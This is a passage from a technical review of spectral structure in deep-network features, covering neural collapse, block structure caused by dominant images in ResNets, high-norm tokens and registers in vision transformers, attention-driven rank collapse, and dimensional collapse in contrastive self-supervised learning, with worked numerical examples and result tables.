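The transformer's training was also short. Papyan and colleagues trained for at least three times as many epochs, and the small transformer trained on MNIST needed more than 400 epochs to bring its within-class measure below even 0.05. In *TGO-III*, the average Fisher ratio fell during the first half of training, then rose past its starting value. The number of components needed to explain 95% of the variance within a class peaked in the first quarter and then declined. Collapse therefore seems to have begun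 in the second half of training, although the effective rank was still high.

Measurements of local dimension fit this reading. *TGO-II* (Kapil and Upla, 2026) estimated local dimension from each image's two nearest neighbours and found that it was highest in the eighth block and among the lowest in the twelfth. Once classes form clusters, an image's nearest neighbours mostly belong to its own class, so this estimate can fall while the class means still span many directions.

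*Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows that the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 collapsed for training images but not for test images. A transformer whose features fully collapsed on its training images could therefore still show substantial variation within classes on the 1,000 validation images.

Kapil and Upla attribute the rise in effective rank mainly to the growing separation of classes, but the timing supports this only for the later epochs. Spectral entropy, the logarithm of effective rank, rose fastest early in training, when the Fisher ratio was falling and the variation within classes was spreading into more directions. This spreading is the more likely cause of the early rise.

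A direct test would be to continue training well past 99% training accuracy and compute the spectrum of the final CLS vectors alone, using equal numbers of training images from each class. If the network is collapsing, the eigenvalues should drop after the 99th, and the first 99 should move closer together as training continues.

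## One dominant direction caused by a few images or tokens

Neural collapse spreads a layer's variance almost evenly over C − 1 directions. In other networks, one direction holds most of the variance, and a small group of extreme samples can cause this. Suppose 99% of images have a total variance of 1 around their mean, and the other 1% all lie at the same point, at a distance of 10 from that mean. The separation between the groups adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 10² = 0.99 to the variance along one direction, as much as the ordinary images contribute across all directions. The first principal component then holds half of the variance, but it mainly describes how 1% of the images differ from the rest.

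In convolutional networks, the extreme samples are whole images. In vision transformers, they can be single tokens.

### Blocks of similar layers in large ResNets

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, trained ResNets of many depths and widths on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Within each network, they compared every pair of layers using linear CKA, which scores the similarity of two layers from 0 to 1. In wide or deep networks, a long run of layers, mostly in the later part of the network, were very similar to one another. These layers form a bright square on a heatmap of the scores, which the paper calls the block structure.

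The block appeared in every training run of one deep and one wide network, although its size and position varied. It also appeared in networks without residual connections, the shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output. The block seems to depend on the network's size relative to its training data, because narrower networks also developed blocks when trained on fewer images.

The formula for linear CKA explains the bright square. For centred feature matrices X and Y, computed from the same images in two layers,

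$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j \lambda_i^X\lambda_j^Y\,\langle u_i^X,u_j^Y\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_i^X)^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_j^Y)^2}}$$

Here λᵢ is the ith eigenvalue of a layer's covariance matrix. The vector uᵢ has one entry per image: the image's projection onto the ith principal component, rescaled so that the whole vector has length 1. The inner product of two such vectors is their cosine. If the first eigenvalue is much larger than the others in both layers, only one term in each sum matters, and

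$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)\approx\langle u_1^X,u_1^Y\rangle^2$$

For example, if both layers have one eigenvalue of 0.91 and nine of 0.01, the denominator is 0.91² + 9 × 0.01² = 0.829. If the first components have a cosine of 0.6 and all other pairs of components are perpendicular, CKA is 0.91² × 0.6² / 0.829 = 0.36, the square of 0.6.

| First components of the two layers | Other nine components | CKA |
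|---|---|---|
| Identical | Perpendicular | 0.999 |
| Cosine of 0.6 | Perpendicular | 0.36 |
| Perpendicular | Identical | 0.001 |

The real networks matched this account. Inside the block, the first principal component explained a large fraction of the variance and was nearly the same from layer to layer. When Nguyen and colleagues removed it from every layer before computing CKA, the block almost vanished. Networks without a block had no dominant first component. Deleting some layers inside the block barely changed accuracy, so those layers contributed little to the output.

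Layers inside the block were very dissimilar between networks that differed only in their random seed, while layers outside it were often similar. This was puzzling because the networks were all trained on the same data, and a component that dominates dozens of layers ought to reflect something important in that data.

### The images behind the first component

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, explained the block structure by examining the images with the largest projections onto the first principal component. In a 164-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most test images had small projections, but a separate group had projections orders of magnitude above the median. These images all had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another trained from a different seed. The same kinds of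 images dominated even distant layers within the block structure. In networks without a block structure, the projections formed a single group and the top images differed between layers.

In networks trained on Patch Camelyon, a set of small images of lymph node tissue, some dominant images shared a clear pink background and others shared large dark spots.

To test whether these images caused the block, the researchers left them out of the analysis without changing the networks. Leaving out the 10% of images with the largest projections eliminated the block in all three ResNet-164 runs and greatly reduced the first component's share of the variance. In one run, leaving out 1% was enough.

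The dominant images also had feature vectors that were much longer than the median and pointed in similar directions. To check that colour was responsible, the researchers copied the top left pixel of an image across the whole picture. For the network with blue dominant images, solid blue pictures produced even longer feature vectors than the photographs, while solid white ones did not. The results were reversed for the network with white dominant images. Because a solid picture contains no object, this is strong evidence that colour was responsible.

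The block forms early in training. In one ResNet-110, the first component explained most of the variance from about step 30. The heatmap changed little after epoch 20 of 300, but the set of dominant images kept changing until much later. Training these networks therefore seems to regularly produce a large first component, while the colour it responds to depends on the initial weights and the order of the training images.

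The component also depends on which images are analyzed. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 showed similar blocks on CIFAR-100 photographs but very different ones on tissue images. An analysis of images without blue backgrounds could miss a direction that would dominate in another set.

These experiments used large networks and small datasets, so they don't show how common dominant images are in networks trained on hundreds of millions of images. Leaving out the most extreme images would be an easy way to find out whether they explain the top component's 78% share in the supervised ConvNeXt-Base.

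### High-norm tokens in vision transformers

Vision transformers can produce outlier patch tokens within a single image. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) plotted the norms of the patch tokens at the output of DINOv2-giant, the largest model in the DINOv2 family. Most norms were between 0 and 100, but 2.37% were above 150. The outliers' norms were roughly ten times those of the other tokens. The outliers separated from the rest around layer 15 of 40 and appeared only after about a third of training. Among six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them.

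The outliers mostly occurred in patches that closely resembled their neighbours, such as plain background. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes to find out what these tokens contained:

| Probe on a single token of DINOv2-giant | Normal token | High-norm token |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch, accuracy | 41.7% | 22.8% |
| Pixels of the patch, error | 18.38 | 25.23 |
| ImageNet class, accuracy | 65.8% | 69.0% |
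| Aircraft type, accuracy | 17.1% | 79.1% |

They concluded that large models reuse uninformative patches to store information about the whole image.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, 2026) found high-norm tokens in some small models too, including the small DeiT-III and the base-size OpenCLIP. In DINOv2-Large, they also found patches that received a lot of attention from the CLS token but did not have a high norm. This mismatch may come from measuring at the final layer, because Ma, Garg and Lucey (*Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing*, 2026) report that norms in this model fall sharply in the last block. One block earlier, the outliers they measured had an average norm of 523, compared with about 54 for other background patches.

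Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked at individual numbers within tokens. In the large CLIP and DINOv2 models, they found that fewer than four activations for an image were far larger than all the others, and called these massive activations. They always occurred in the same few features but in varying patches, and their values hardly changed from image to image. Setting the two largest to zero in CLIP greatly reduced accuracy, but setting them to their average values had almost no effect, so the network depends on these values but uses them as constants.

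The large MAE model had one feature with large values in every token, but no massive activations. A similar feature could have caused the single shared direction that dominated the uncentred analysis of a smaller MAE model.

### How the tokens form and what they encode

A handful of neurons can create the outliers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) tracked token norms through OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 on 1,000 images. The outliers appeared after the layer 6 MLP, the part of the transformer block that processes each token separately. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active at outlier positions.

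The researchers then copied each such neuron's highest activation to a patch they chose and set its activations elsewhere to zero. The high norm moved to that patch, which shows that these neurons determine where outliers form. Editing random neurons had little effect. In a related CLIP model, misleading text written across objects caused the model to misclassify 50.5% of images. Moving outliers onto the text reduced this to 7.5%, and blanking out the text reduced it to 7.6%, so a patch loses most of its local content when it becomes an outlier.

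Ma and colleagues found that, in DINOv2-Large, the future outliers attended unusually strongly to the CLS token before their norms grew, with a weight that reached 0.40 in layer 15. Their norms rose sharply around layer 17, and the CLS token began to attend heavily to them around layers 18 to 20. Limiting the attention from patches to the CLS token reduced the average outlier norm from 523 with no limit to 173 with a maximum weight of 0.1, and to 124 with no such attention. This attention is therefore only one of the causes, since 124 is still more than twice the norm of an ordinary token.

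*SINDER* (Wang, Zhang and Salzmann, 2024) explains why the outliers have similar directions. It approximates each layer of DINOv2-giant by a matrix and multiplies the matrices together. Multiplying a vector by these matrices in turn tends to lengthen it and turn it towards the product's strongest output direction. After layer 20, this direction was very close to that of the measured outliers, even though it was calculated from the network's weights alone.

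On 500 ImageNet images, the average angle between outliers in the same image was 3.1 degrees, compared with 72.8 degrees among all patch tokens. Between images, the outliers' average directions differed by only 5.5 degrees. Wang and colleagues conclude, contrary to Darcet and colleagues, that outliers contain essentially no information about the image.

The angles don't support such a strong conclusion. The average norm was 434 for outlier tokens and 57.6 for other tokens. Two vectors of length 434 that are 5.5 degrees apart differ by a vector of length about 42, nearly three quarters of the length of an ordinary token. A difference that large can carry a lot of information about the image, and the 79.1% accuracy on aircraft types shows that the outlier tokens do contain some.

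The network may nevertheless make little use of the information that a probe can read from these tokens. Sun and colleagues tested models trained with registers, extra tokens that take over the outliers' role. They replaced every register at every layer with its average over 10,000 images. ImageNet accuracy stayed at 87.0% in the giant model and fell from 81.9% to 81.7% in the small one.

Varma, Rufail and colleagues proposed in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (October 2026) that outliers mainly encode texture and background, while registers encode objects and other high-level concepts. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a combination of a few learned features, on layer 8 of two small DINOv2 models, one with registers and one without. They then used a language model that accepts images to describe the patches that activated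 each feature most.

The evidence for outliers in DINOv2-Small is weak. Darcet and colleagues found none in the DINOv2 model of that size, and Varma and colleagues selected the top 2.37% of tokens by norm, a cutoff that selects tokens even when a model has no outliers. Outliers also tend to form in plain background, so descriptions of the image patches at their positions would mention background regardless of what the tokens encoded.

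Varma and colleagues also removed the five most active features from each kind of token. Removing them from registers reduced the similarity of the model's patch vectors to their original values by 48.17%, while removing them from outliers reduced it by 0.31%. But removing the five least active register features caused almost the same fall, 47.05%, so the result is weak evidence about what the most active features mean. They attribute the fall to a failure of the register system as a whole, which also occurred when they replaced two of the four registers with averages. This explanation is hard to reconcile with the 0.2-point loss of accuracy in the earlier experiment, unless patch vectors can change greatly without affecting classification.

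### From high-norm tokens to a first component

Pooling the tokens of many images can turn the outliers' common direction into the first principal component. For example, 2.37% of tokens might have a norm of 434 and the rest a norm of 57.6. The outliers then contribute 0.0237 × 434² ≈ 4,460 to the average squared norm, and the other tokens contribute 0.9763 × 57.6² ≈ 3,240. The outliers therefore account for 58% of the uncentred total, nearly all of it along one direction. If the ordinary tokens average to zero, that direction still holds about 57% of the variance after the mean is subtracted.

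The norms, angles and percentage of outliers are measurements, but the 57% is an inference because it combines figures from two sets of images and assumes that ordinary tokens have a mean of zero. Only an eigenvalue calculation on the pooled tokens can confirm it.

The best direct evidence comes from language models. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove a lower bound for an uncentred matrix in which one row is very long. Let M be the squared norm of that row, R the sum of the squared norms of the other rows, and α the fraction of R that lies along the long row's direction. Then the largest squared singular value satisfies

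$$\sigma_1^2\ge M+\alpha R$$

The right-hand side is the sum of the squared projections of all rows onto the direction of the long row. The left-hand side is the maximum of this sum over all directions, so it is at least as large. The squared singular values add up to M + R, so if a token has M = 9R, the first share is at least 90%. With T rows, centring removes only a fraction 1/T of M if the other rows average to zero, so the argument still largely holds after centring.

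In several language models, the first token's vector became extremely long in the middle layers just as the spectrum became concentrated. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first MLP's contribution to that token in LLaMA3 8B, the entropy of the spectrum stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of falling to 0.02. This is good evidence that the long vector caused the concentration. The algebra also applies to images, but the experiment doesn't show how often this happens in vision transformers.

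The choice of activations can hide the effect. After LayerNorm has equalised the tokens' lengths, the outliers in the DINOv2-giant example could account for only about 2% of the variance. A matrix of CLS vectors contains no patch outliers. If an analyst averages the patches of each image, the first component may still reflect how many outliers each image has.

### Finding the samples responsible

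A simple test shows whether a dominant component depends on a few samples:

1. Project every centred feature vector onto the first eigenvector and record its norm. Keep track of the image and, for tokens, the position.
2. Plot both quantities and inspect the samples at the extremes. A separate group of large values is a warning sign, as is a shared colour or a concentration of tokens in plain background.
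3. Remove the 1% of samples with the largest absolute projections, then the top 10%. For tokens, also try removing those above a visible break in the norms.
4. After each removal, recompute the mean, the covariance matrix and its eigenvectors, and compare the new spectrum with the old one.
5. As a control, remove the same number of samples at random.

Removing extreme samples always shrinks the first component. If the projections follow a normal distribution and the first component holds 80% of the variance, removing the top 1% lowers its share to about 79%, and removing the top 10% lowers it to about 71%. A fall from 80% to 10% would mean that a few samples had created most of the component. If the share barely changes, the component has another cause, such as a single feature that varies strongly in all images.

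The kurtosis of the projections is a useful check. It is 3 for a normal distribution, but about 98 if 1% of the images provide all the variance. The estimated eigenvalue of such a component is also imprecise, because the number of extreme images changes from sample to sample. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is about 10%, compared with 1.4% for normally distributed projections.

Massive tokens must be removed after the network has run, by deleting their rows from the saved feature matrix. *Artifacts and Attention Sinks* (Lu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found two or three such tokens per image in CLIP ViT-L/14. When these tokens were masked inside the network, other tokens became massive in their place.

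Dividing every vector by its norm does not fully substitute for removing the dominant images either. In the ResNets, cosine similarity, which ignores norms, still separated the dominant images from the rest because their directions also differed. Removing the dominant images eliminated the blocks under every similarity function that Nguyen and colleagues tried.

### Changing the training of convolutional networks

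Removing the extreme samples and reporting them separately is usually enough when interpreting a finished network. Preventing the dominant component requires changing the training, which produces a different network.

Since background colour was a common cause, Nguyen and colleagues tried colour augmentation in 2022. During training, they randomly dropped colour channels and changed the images' brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. This made the blocks much weaker. Colour augmentation is sensible when colour is irrelevant to the task, but it may discard useful information when colour matters, as it can in stained tissue.

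They also penalised the dominant component directly by adding this term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\,\max\left(\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_i\lambda_i}-0.2,\;0\right)$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero until the first component explains more than 20% of the variance in a layer. At every training step, one multiplication by the matrix XᵀX updates an estimate of the first eigenvector, which is much cheaper than computing the full spectrum. The penalty eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy:

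| Training data | Network | Standard training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 77.8% | 79.2% |
| 6% of CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10 times as wide | 80.3% | 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-164 | 94.4% | 94.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-38, 10 times as wide | 95.7% | 95.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-224 | 74.0% | 75.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-38, 10 times as wide | 80.5% | 81.1% |

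The gains are small on the full CIFAR-10 and about one percentage point elsewhere. They don't prove that the dominant component was harmful, because the penalty may help in other ways.

Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes parallel branches of a network during training, also eliminated the blocks. Starting from a pretrained network or using batches of 16 images instead of 128 weakened them. The penalty, Shake-Shake and pretraining each made networks trained from different seeds more similar to one another.

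### Registers for vision transformers

Darcet and colleagues added registers to the input of each transformer. Registers are learned tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image, and the network discards them at the output. After training with registers, the patch tokens no longer had high-norm outliers. One register was enough to remove the visible artefacts from the attention maps, but the researchers used four by default.

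Registers usually require training a model from scratch, so Jiang and colleagues developed a way to add one to a trained model. They append a token of zeros to the input, copy the highest activations of the outlier-forming neurons to it and set those neurons to zero everywhere else. The outliers then form in the extra token. Switching the neurons off without adding the token reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by about 20%.

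The table compares both methods on ImageNet classification, segmentation (labelling every pixel of a scene) and object discovery (locating objects without labels). Higher is better in every column.

| Study and model | Registers | ImageNet | Segmentation | Object discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darcet and colleagues, DINOv2 | None | 84.3 | 46.6 | 35.3 |
| | Trained | 84.8 | 47.9 | 55.4 |
| Darcet and colleagues, DeiT-III | None | 84.7 | 38.9 | 11.7 |
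| | Trained | 84.7 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| Darcet and colleagues, OpenCLIP | None | 78.2 | 26.6 | 38.8 |
| | Trained | 78.1 | 26.7 | 37.1 |
| Jiang and colleagues, DINOv2 | None | 86.3 | 48.2 | 32.2 |
| | Trained | 86.7 | 49.1 | 56.2 |
| | Added afterwards | 86.3 | 49.1 | 53.8 |
| Jiang and colleagues, OpenCLIP | None | 77.4 | 40.2 | 30.8 |
| | Added afterwards | 77.5 | 40.3 | 30.9 |

Adding registers substantially improves only object discovery, and only in DINOv2 and DeiT-III. Object discovery compares patches with one another, so a few background tokens with very large norms can distort its results. For OpenCLIP, Darcet and colleagues ran it on the value vectors, the part of each token that attention passes on to other tokens. These vectors already looked free of outliers without registers, which probably explains why OpenCLIP didn't improve.

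*DINOv3* compares adding four registers with adding a learned bias to the attention calculation in a model with 7 billion parameters. The scores were nearly the same (86.6 and 53.0 with registers, 86.5 and 52.7 with the bias), and the final models use registers. The paper also reports outliers in individual features, which are a separate problem from outlier patches.

Adding registers moves the high-norm outliers into the registers. In the DINOv2 model with four registers, Darcet and colleagues found that all the remaining high-norm tokens were registers. Pooling all output tokens, including the registers, could therefore recreate the dominant component. Excluding the registers should make the spectrum of the patch tokens less concentrated, but this is inferred from the norms. Computing the eigenvalues with and without the registers would test this.

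## Loss of rank from attention and from self-supervised training

A layer can lose feature directions even when no image or token is extreme. In a vision transformer, attention averages tokens, so the tokens of an image can become more alike with depth. Researchers call this over-smoothing or rank collapse. In self-supervised training, a network can leave part of its feature space unused for every image, a problem called dimensional collapse.

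### Repeated averaging by attention

An attention head applies a learned linear map to every token, then replaces each token with a weighted average of the results. To find the weights for a token, the head scores it against every token and applies softmax, which takes the exponential of each score and divides by the sum of the exponentials, so the weights are positive and add up to 1. The weights for all n tokens form an n × n attention matrix A. If we ignore the linear map, one layer of attention turns the token matrix X into AX.

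Suppose an image has three tokens, (3, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0), and each gives a weight of 0.6 to itself and 0.2 to each of the others. The weighted averaging leaves their mean at (1, 1) and multiplies each token's difference from that mean by 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4.

| Layers | Tokens | Cosine of the first two | Top-component share, uncentred | Top-component share, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (3, 0), (0, 3), (0, 0) | 0 | 50% | 75% |
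| 1 | (1.8, 0.6), (0.6, 1.8), (0.6, 0.6) | 0.60 | 82% | 75% |
| 2 | (1.32, 0.84), (0.84, 1.32), (0.84, 0.84) | 0.91 | 96% | 75% |
| 3 | (1.13, 0.94), (0.94, 1.13), (0.94, 0.94) | 0.98 | 99% | 75% |

The token matrix approaches a rank-one matrix with three identical rows. The centred share never changes, because averaging shrinks both centred eigenvalues by the same factor, from 3 and 1 to 0.012 and 0.004. An analyst who subtracts each image's mean and reports only shares would therefore miss the collapse.

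The eigenvalues of this attention matrix are 1, 0.4 and 0.4. The first is always 1, because averaging identical tokens returns the same tokens. The gap 1 − |λ2|, here 0.6, measures how quickly repeated averaging removes differences between tokens. The relative spectral gap of a covariance matrix is a different quantity, which measures how well the data determine an eigenvector. In the example, the relative gap of the centred token covariance is (3 − 1)/3 = 67% at every layer.

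Real attention recalculates its weights at every layer, which can make the collapse much faster. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, explain why:

1. Write the token matrix as a shared vector repeated in every row plus a residual R, which holds each token's difference from that vector.
2. The scores come from products of pairs of tokens. Softmax ignores any amount that is the same across all of one token's scores. What remains is a set of scores common to all tokens, plus differences proportional to the square of R.
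3. If R is small, all tokens therefore use almost the same weights.
4. Exactly equal weights would give every token the same average. The new residual comes only from the small differences in the weights, multiplied by R, so it is proportional to the cube of R.

For a single head, the bound for one layer is

$$\lVert R_{\text{new}}\rVert \le \frac{4\beta}{\sqrt{d_{qk}}}\,\lVert R\rVert^3$$

where β limits the size of the head's weights and d_qk is the length of the vectors that it compares. If the factor in front were 1, a residual of 0.1 would fall to 0.001 after one layer and to a billionth after two. With the fixed weights of the example, it would fall only to 0.04 and 0.016.

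### Skip connections and feed-forward layers

In the example, a skip (or residual) connection, which turns AX into X + AX, delays the collapse but does not prevent it. Each layer then multiplies the mean by 2 and the differences by 1.4, so the size of the differences relative to the mean shrinks to 0.7 of its previous value, instead of 0.4. After three layers the uncentred top-component share is 86%, instead of 99% without the connection, but after ten it is 99.9%.

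The learned linear map can prevent this smoothing. If the map multiplies every vector by −0.5, the block halves the tokens' mean but multiplies the differences between them by 0.8, so the tokens become less alike relative to their mean. With a skip connection, training can therefore make attention either smooth the tokens or sharpen their differences.

Dong and colleagues prove that some weights keep the residual from shrinking, however deep the network is. The simplest example is a linear map that outputs zero. Their proof doesn't show that trained networks use such weights, and they leave a tight lower bound as an open problem.

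The feed-forward layer (the MLP) can stretch small differences between tokens, but it can't separate identical tokens because it processes each token separately. It contributes a factor to the bound equal to the most it can stretch the distance between two inputs. Layer normalisation doesn't help prevent loss of rank in this analysis, because rescaling a matrix's rows or columns can't raise its rank.

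To test the theory, Dong and colleagues removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. The tokens of Wikipedia excerpts quickly became almost identical with depth, in both trained and untrained models. Keeping the feed-forward layers did not seem to help, although the researchers caution that removing skip connections gives those layers inputs unlike the ones they were trained on. The experiment shows that skip connections matter, but it did not measure how similar tokens become in an intact image model.

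### Measurements on trained vision transformers

Noguchi and Kawahara (2025), in *Wavy Transformer*, compare attention to the diffusion of heat: each layer moves every token part of the way towards an average, as temperatures even out in a solid. Their derivation leaves out the learned linear map, which can reverse the effect. To counteract smoothing, they add a momentum term that carries over part of each token's previous change. The light version adds only this term, while the full version also gives it its own normalisation and feed-forward calculations. They tested both in DeiT, a 12-layer vision transformer:

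| Model | Attention gap | Variance among tokens | ImageNet accuracy (DeiT-Tiny) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.836 | 2.480 | 72.17% |
| Full momentum | 0.629 | 2.609 | 72.33% |
| Light momentum | 0.730 | 2.109 | 73.09% |

A gap of 0.836 means the second eigenvalue is 0.164 in absolute value. Twelve rounds of averaging at that rate would shrink differences between tokens to less than a billionth of their original size. The standard model still has about as much variance among tokens as the modified ones, so the rest of the network must be counteracting most of the smoothing.

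Noguchi and Kawahara read a smaller gap and a larger variance as signs of less over-smoothing. The results are mixed by that standard, because the light version has the smallest variance and the highest accuracy. The table therefore gives little reason to think that similarity between tokens was what limited the standard model.

Kapil and Upla found that ViT-Small/16 used more directions in deep blocks, but this does not rule out collapse within each image. Their matrices pooled tokens from 1,000 images, so the matrices could have had a high rank even if all the tokens within each image had been identical.

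The attention matrices themselves can be close to low rank. Li and Yao (November 2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, propose a simplified model of why. They replace the score matrix with a diagonal matrix that has the same singular values. With 577 tokens, a token whose diagonal score is s gives itself a weight of

$$\frac{e^s}{e^s+576}$$

This is 3% for a score of 3, 50% for a score of about 6.4, and 93% for a score of 9. Tokens with scores well below 6.4 all compute nearly the same plain average, so together they contribute one direction. If k tokens have scores well above 6.4, the attention matrix keeps about k + 1 directions.

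Li and Yao compared this model with the real attention matrices of a pretrained ViT-B/16, using 20 images and 12 heads per layer. They sorted the 577 singular values of each real matrix and of its simplified counterpart, then averaged the absolute differences. The medians for the 12 layers were between 0.037 and 0.104.

This agreement is weaker than it looks, because the average gives all 577 singular values equal weight. If the 20 largest each differed by 1, the average would rise by only 0.035. In the language model GPT-2 with 1,024 tokens, for example, the median difference was 0.094, but the median stable rank was 1.18 for the real matrices and 27.51 for the simplified ones.

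Li and Yao also point out that the spectra of individual heads don't determine the spectrum of the layer's output. If 12 heads each keep the plain average and one other direction, the combined output could span from 2 to 13 directions, depending on how much those other directions overlap.

### Dimensional collapse in self-supervised training

A self-supervised network trained to match the vectors of two altered copies (augmentations) of an image could do so by giving every image the same vector. SimCLR prevents this with a contrastive loss, which also pushes the vectors of different images apart. One might expect this repulsion to spread the vectors over all available directions.

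Jing, Vincent and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Dimensional Collapse in Contrastive Self-supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR on ImageNet for 100 epochs and computed the covariance of its 128-dimensional embeddings on the validation images. Some of the eigenvalues were nearly zero. They propose two causes, strong augmentation and the way stacked layers learn, and demonstrate each in a small linear network.

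For a network with one linear layer W, they show that training changes the weights according to

$$\frac{dW}{dt}=W(\Sigma_0-\Sigma_1)$$

where Σ0 is a weighted covariance of the differences between images and Σ1 is a weighted covariance of the differences between copies of the same image. If a direction has a variance of 1 between images and 0.5 between copies, its weights grow. If the variance between copies is 2, its weights decay as e^(−t) and fall below 1% of their starting size by t = 5. The proof treats both matrices as fixed, although in real training their weightings change.

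In the experiment, the data had 16 independent features with equal variance, and augmentation added noise to eight of them. When the noise was strong enough, singular values of the 16 × 16 weight matrix vanished.

Strong augmentation removes feature directions that encode the properties it varies. If colour varies more between augmented copies of an image than between different images, the network learns to ignore colour, even if a later task depends on it.

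Collapse can also occur when augmentation is weak, provided that the network has at least two layers. With two linear layers, the singular vectors of the adjacent weight matrices become aligned during training. Let a and b be the singular values of the two layers along one aligned direction, and let r be the excess of image variance over augmentation variance there. Then

$$\frac{da}{dt}=r\,a\,b^2,\qquad \frac{db}{dt}=r\,b\,a^2$$

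If a and b are equal, each grows at a rate proportional to its cube, so strong directions grow much faster than weak ones. For example, if r = 1 in two directions and the singular values start at 0.5 in one and 0.1 in the other, they reach 2.24 and 0.102 at t = 1.9. The output variance depends on the fourth power of these values, so the ratio of the variances in the two directions rises from 625 to about 231,000. In a network with one layer, both directions would grow by the same factor and the ratio would stay at 25.

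Jing and colleagues tested this with two 16 × 16 weight matrices that started with distinct singular values. The layers aligned as predicted, the smallest singular values stayed far below the others, and the embedding covariance developed a tail of small eigenvalues. The weak directions did not disappear, so "low rank" here means a very uneven spectrum. If several singular values had started out equal, only the subspaces spanned by their singular vectors would have aligned, not the individual vectors.

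SimCLR normally applies its loss to the output of a projector that is discarded after training. Jing and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with different projectors, then fitted linear classifiers to the backbone features, the 2,048 features that enter the projector.

| Projector | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two layers, nonlinear | 66.5% |
| One linear layer, fixed at low rank | 62.3% |
| One linear layer, trained | 61.1% |
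| None | 51.5% |
| None, with the loss applied to a fixed subset of the features (DirectCLR) | 62.7% |

The backbone features collapsed without a projector but largely kept their directions with one. Jing and colleagues' own method, DirectCLR, also prevented collapse, because the last block of the ResNet acts as a projector and its skip connection passes information into the features that the loss does not use. They acknowledge that their linear theory doesn't fully explain why a nonlinear projector prevents collapse.

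Other changes to the method can flatten the embedding spectrum. In *Probabilistic Variational Contrastive Learning* (2025), embeddings from a probabilistic version of SimCLR had nearly twice as many dominant components as those from the original on CIFAR-100.

### Penalties on variance and correlation

VICReg and Barlow Twins are designed to prevent collapse through loss terms that act on the covariance of the embeddings. Leznik (2026) compares their effects in *Metric-Aware Principal Component Analysis (MAPCA)*. VICReg's variance term keeps the variance of each feature above a minimum, so it acts only on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Barlow Twins computes the correlations between the features of two copies of each image and pushes the correlation matrix towards the identity, which also removes correlations between different features.

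The variance term cannot prevent dimensional collapse by itself. Two features with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.99 satisfy it, but their covariance matrix has eigenvalues of 1.99 and 0.01. VICReg therefore also penalises the covariances between features. If these fall to zero while the variances stay at 1, both eigenvalues become 1.

Full success would replace a concentrated spectrum with one of equal eigenvalues, whose eigenvectors, as Leznik notes, are not unique.

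These penalties usually act on the projector's output, while later tasks use the backbone. A nonlinear projector can satisfy the penalty without increasing the rank of the backbone's output. Demirel, Dominé and colleagues (2026) give a simple example in *λ-JEPA*. Suppose the backbone outputs (x, 0), where x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the projector turns this into (x, |x|). The backbone covariance has eigenvalues 2/3 and 0, so its rank is one, but the projected covariance has eigenvalues 2/3 and 2/9, so its rank is two.

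### The layer next to the loss

Manna, Mandal and colleagues (September 2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, trained SimCLR with and without a projector on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 to locate the collapse. Without a projector, the spectrum of the encoder's last layer fell sharply, while that of the layer before it barely changed. With a projector, the weak directions appeared in the projector's last layer. They conclude that collapse mainly affects whichever layer feeds the loss, so the projector protects the encoder by feeding the loss in its place.

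There could still be some concentration in earlier layers, since the comparison would miss a weak tail that both networks share. In the two-layer example above, the variance ratio is 481 after the first layer and about 231,000 after the second, so the last layer would show a far steeper drop even though both layers contribute.

A penalty that removes correlations does not make the projector unnecessary. Barlow Twins without a projector collapsed even more than SimCLR without one.

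Manna and colleagues also dispute the explanation behind WeRank, an earlier method that regularises the weights of every layer because it attributes collapse to low-rank weights in earlier layers. They show that a near-zero eigenvalue can arise in several ways:

- The last layer's weights can be very small along that direction.
- The last layer can read directions to which the previous layer gives little weight.
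- The two layers together can read directions in which their input varies little.

A collapsed spectrum does not prove that the weights have low rank. Suppose a layer receives two features with variance 1, multiplies one by 10 and divides the other by 10. If the next layer outputs only the second feature, that output has a variance of 0.01, although both weight matrices have full rank.

The paper overstates its case in claiming that misalignment can cause collapse even if the earlier weights and features are well conditioned, that is, have no weak directions. The last layer then has no weak direction to read, so only small weights in that layer can produce a small eigenvalue.

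The measured weights support this last cause. In the encoders trained without a projector, some channels of the final convolution had weights close to zero. Manna and colleagues therefore penalise the difference between WWᵀ and the identity matrix in the last layer only. The penalty raised SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by more than one percentage point.

In another experiment, they fixed some of the encoder's 512 outputs at zero and trained it without a projector. They then classified images by their 200 nearest neighbours:

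| Outputs fixed at zero | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
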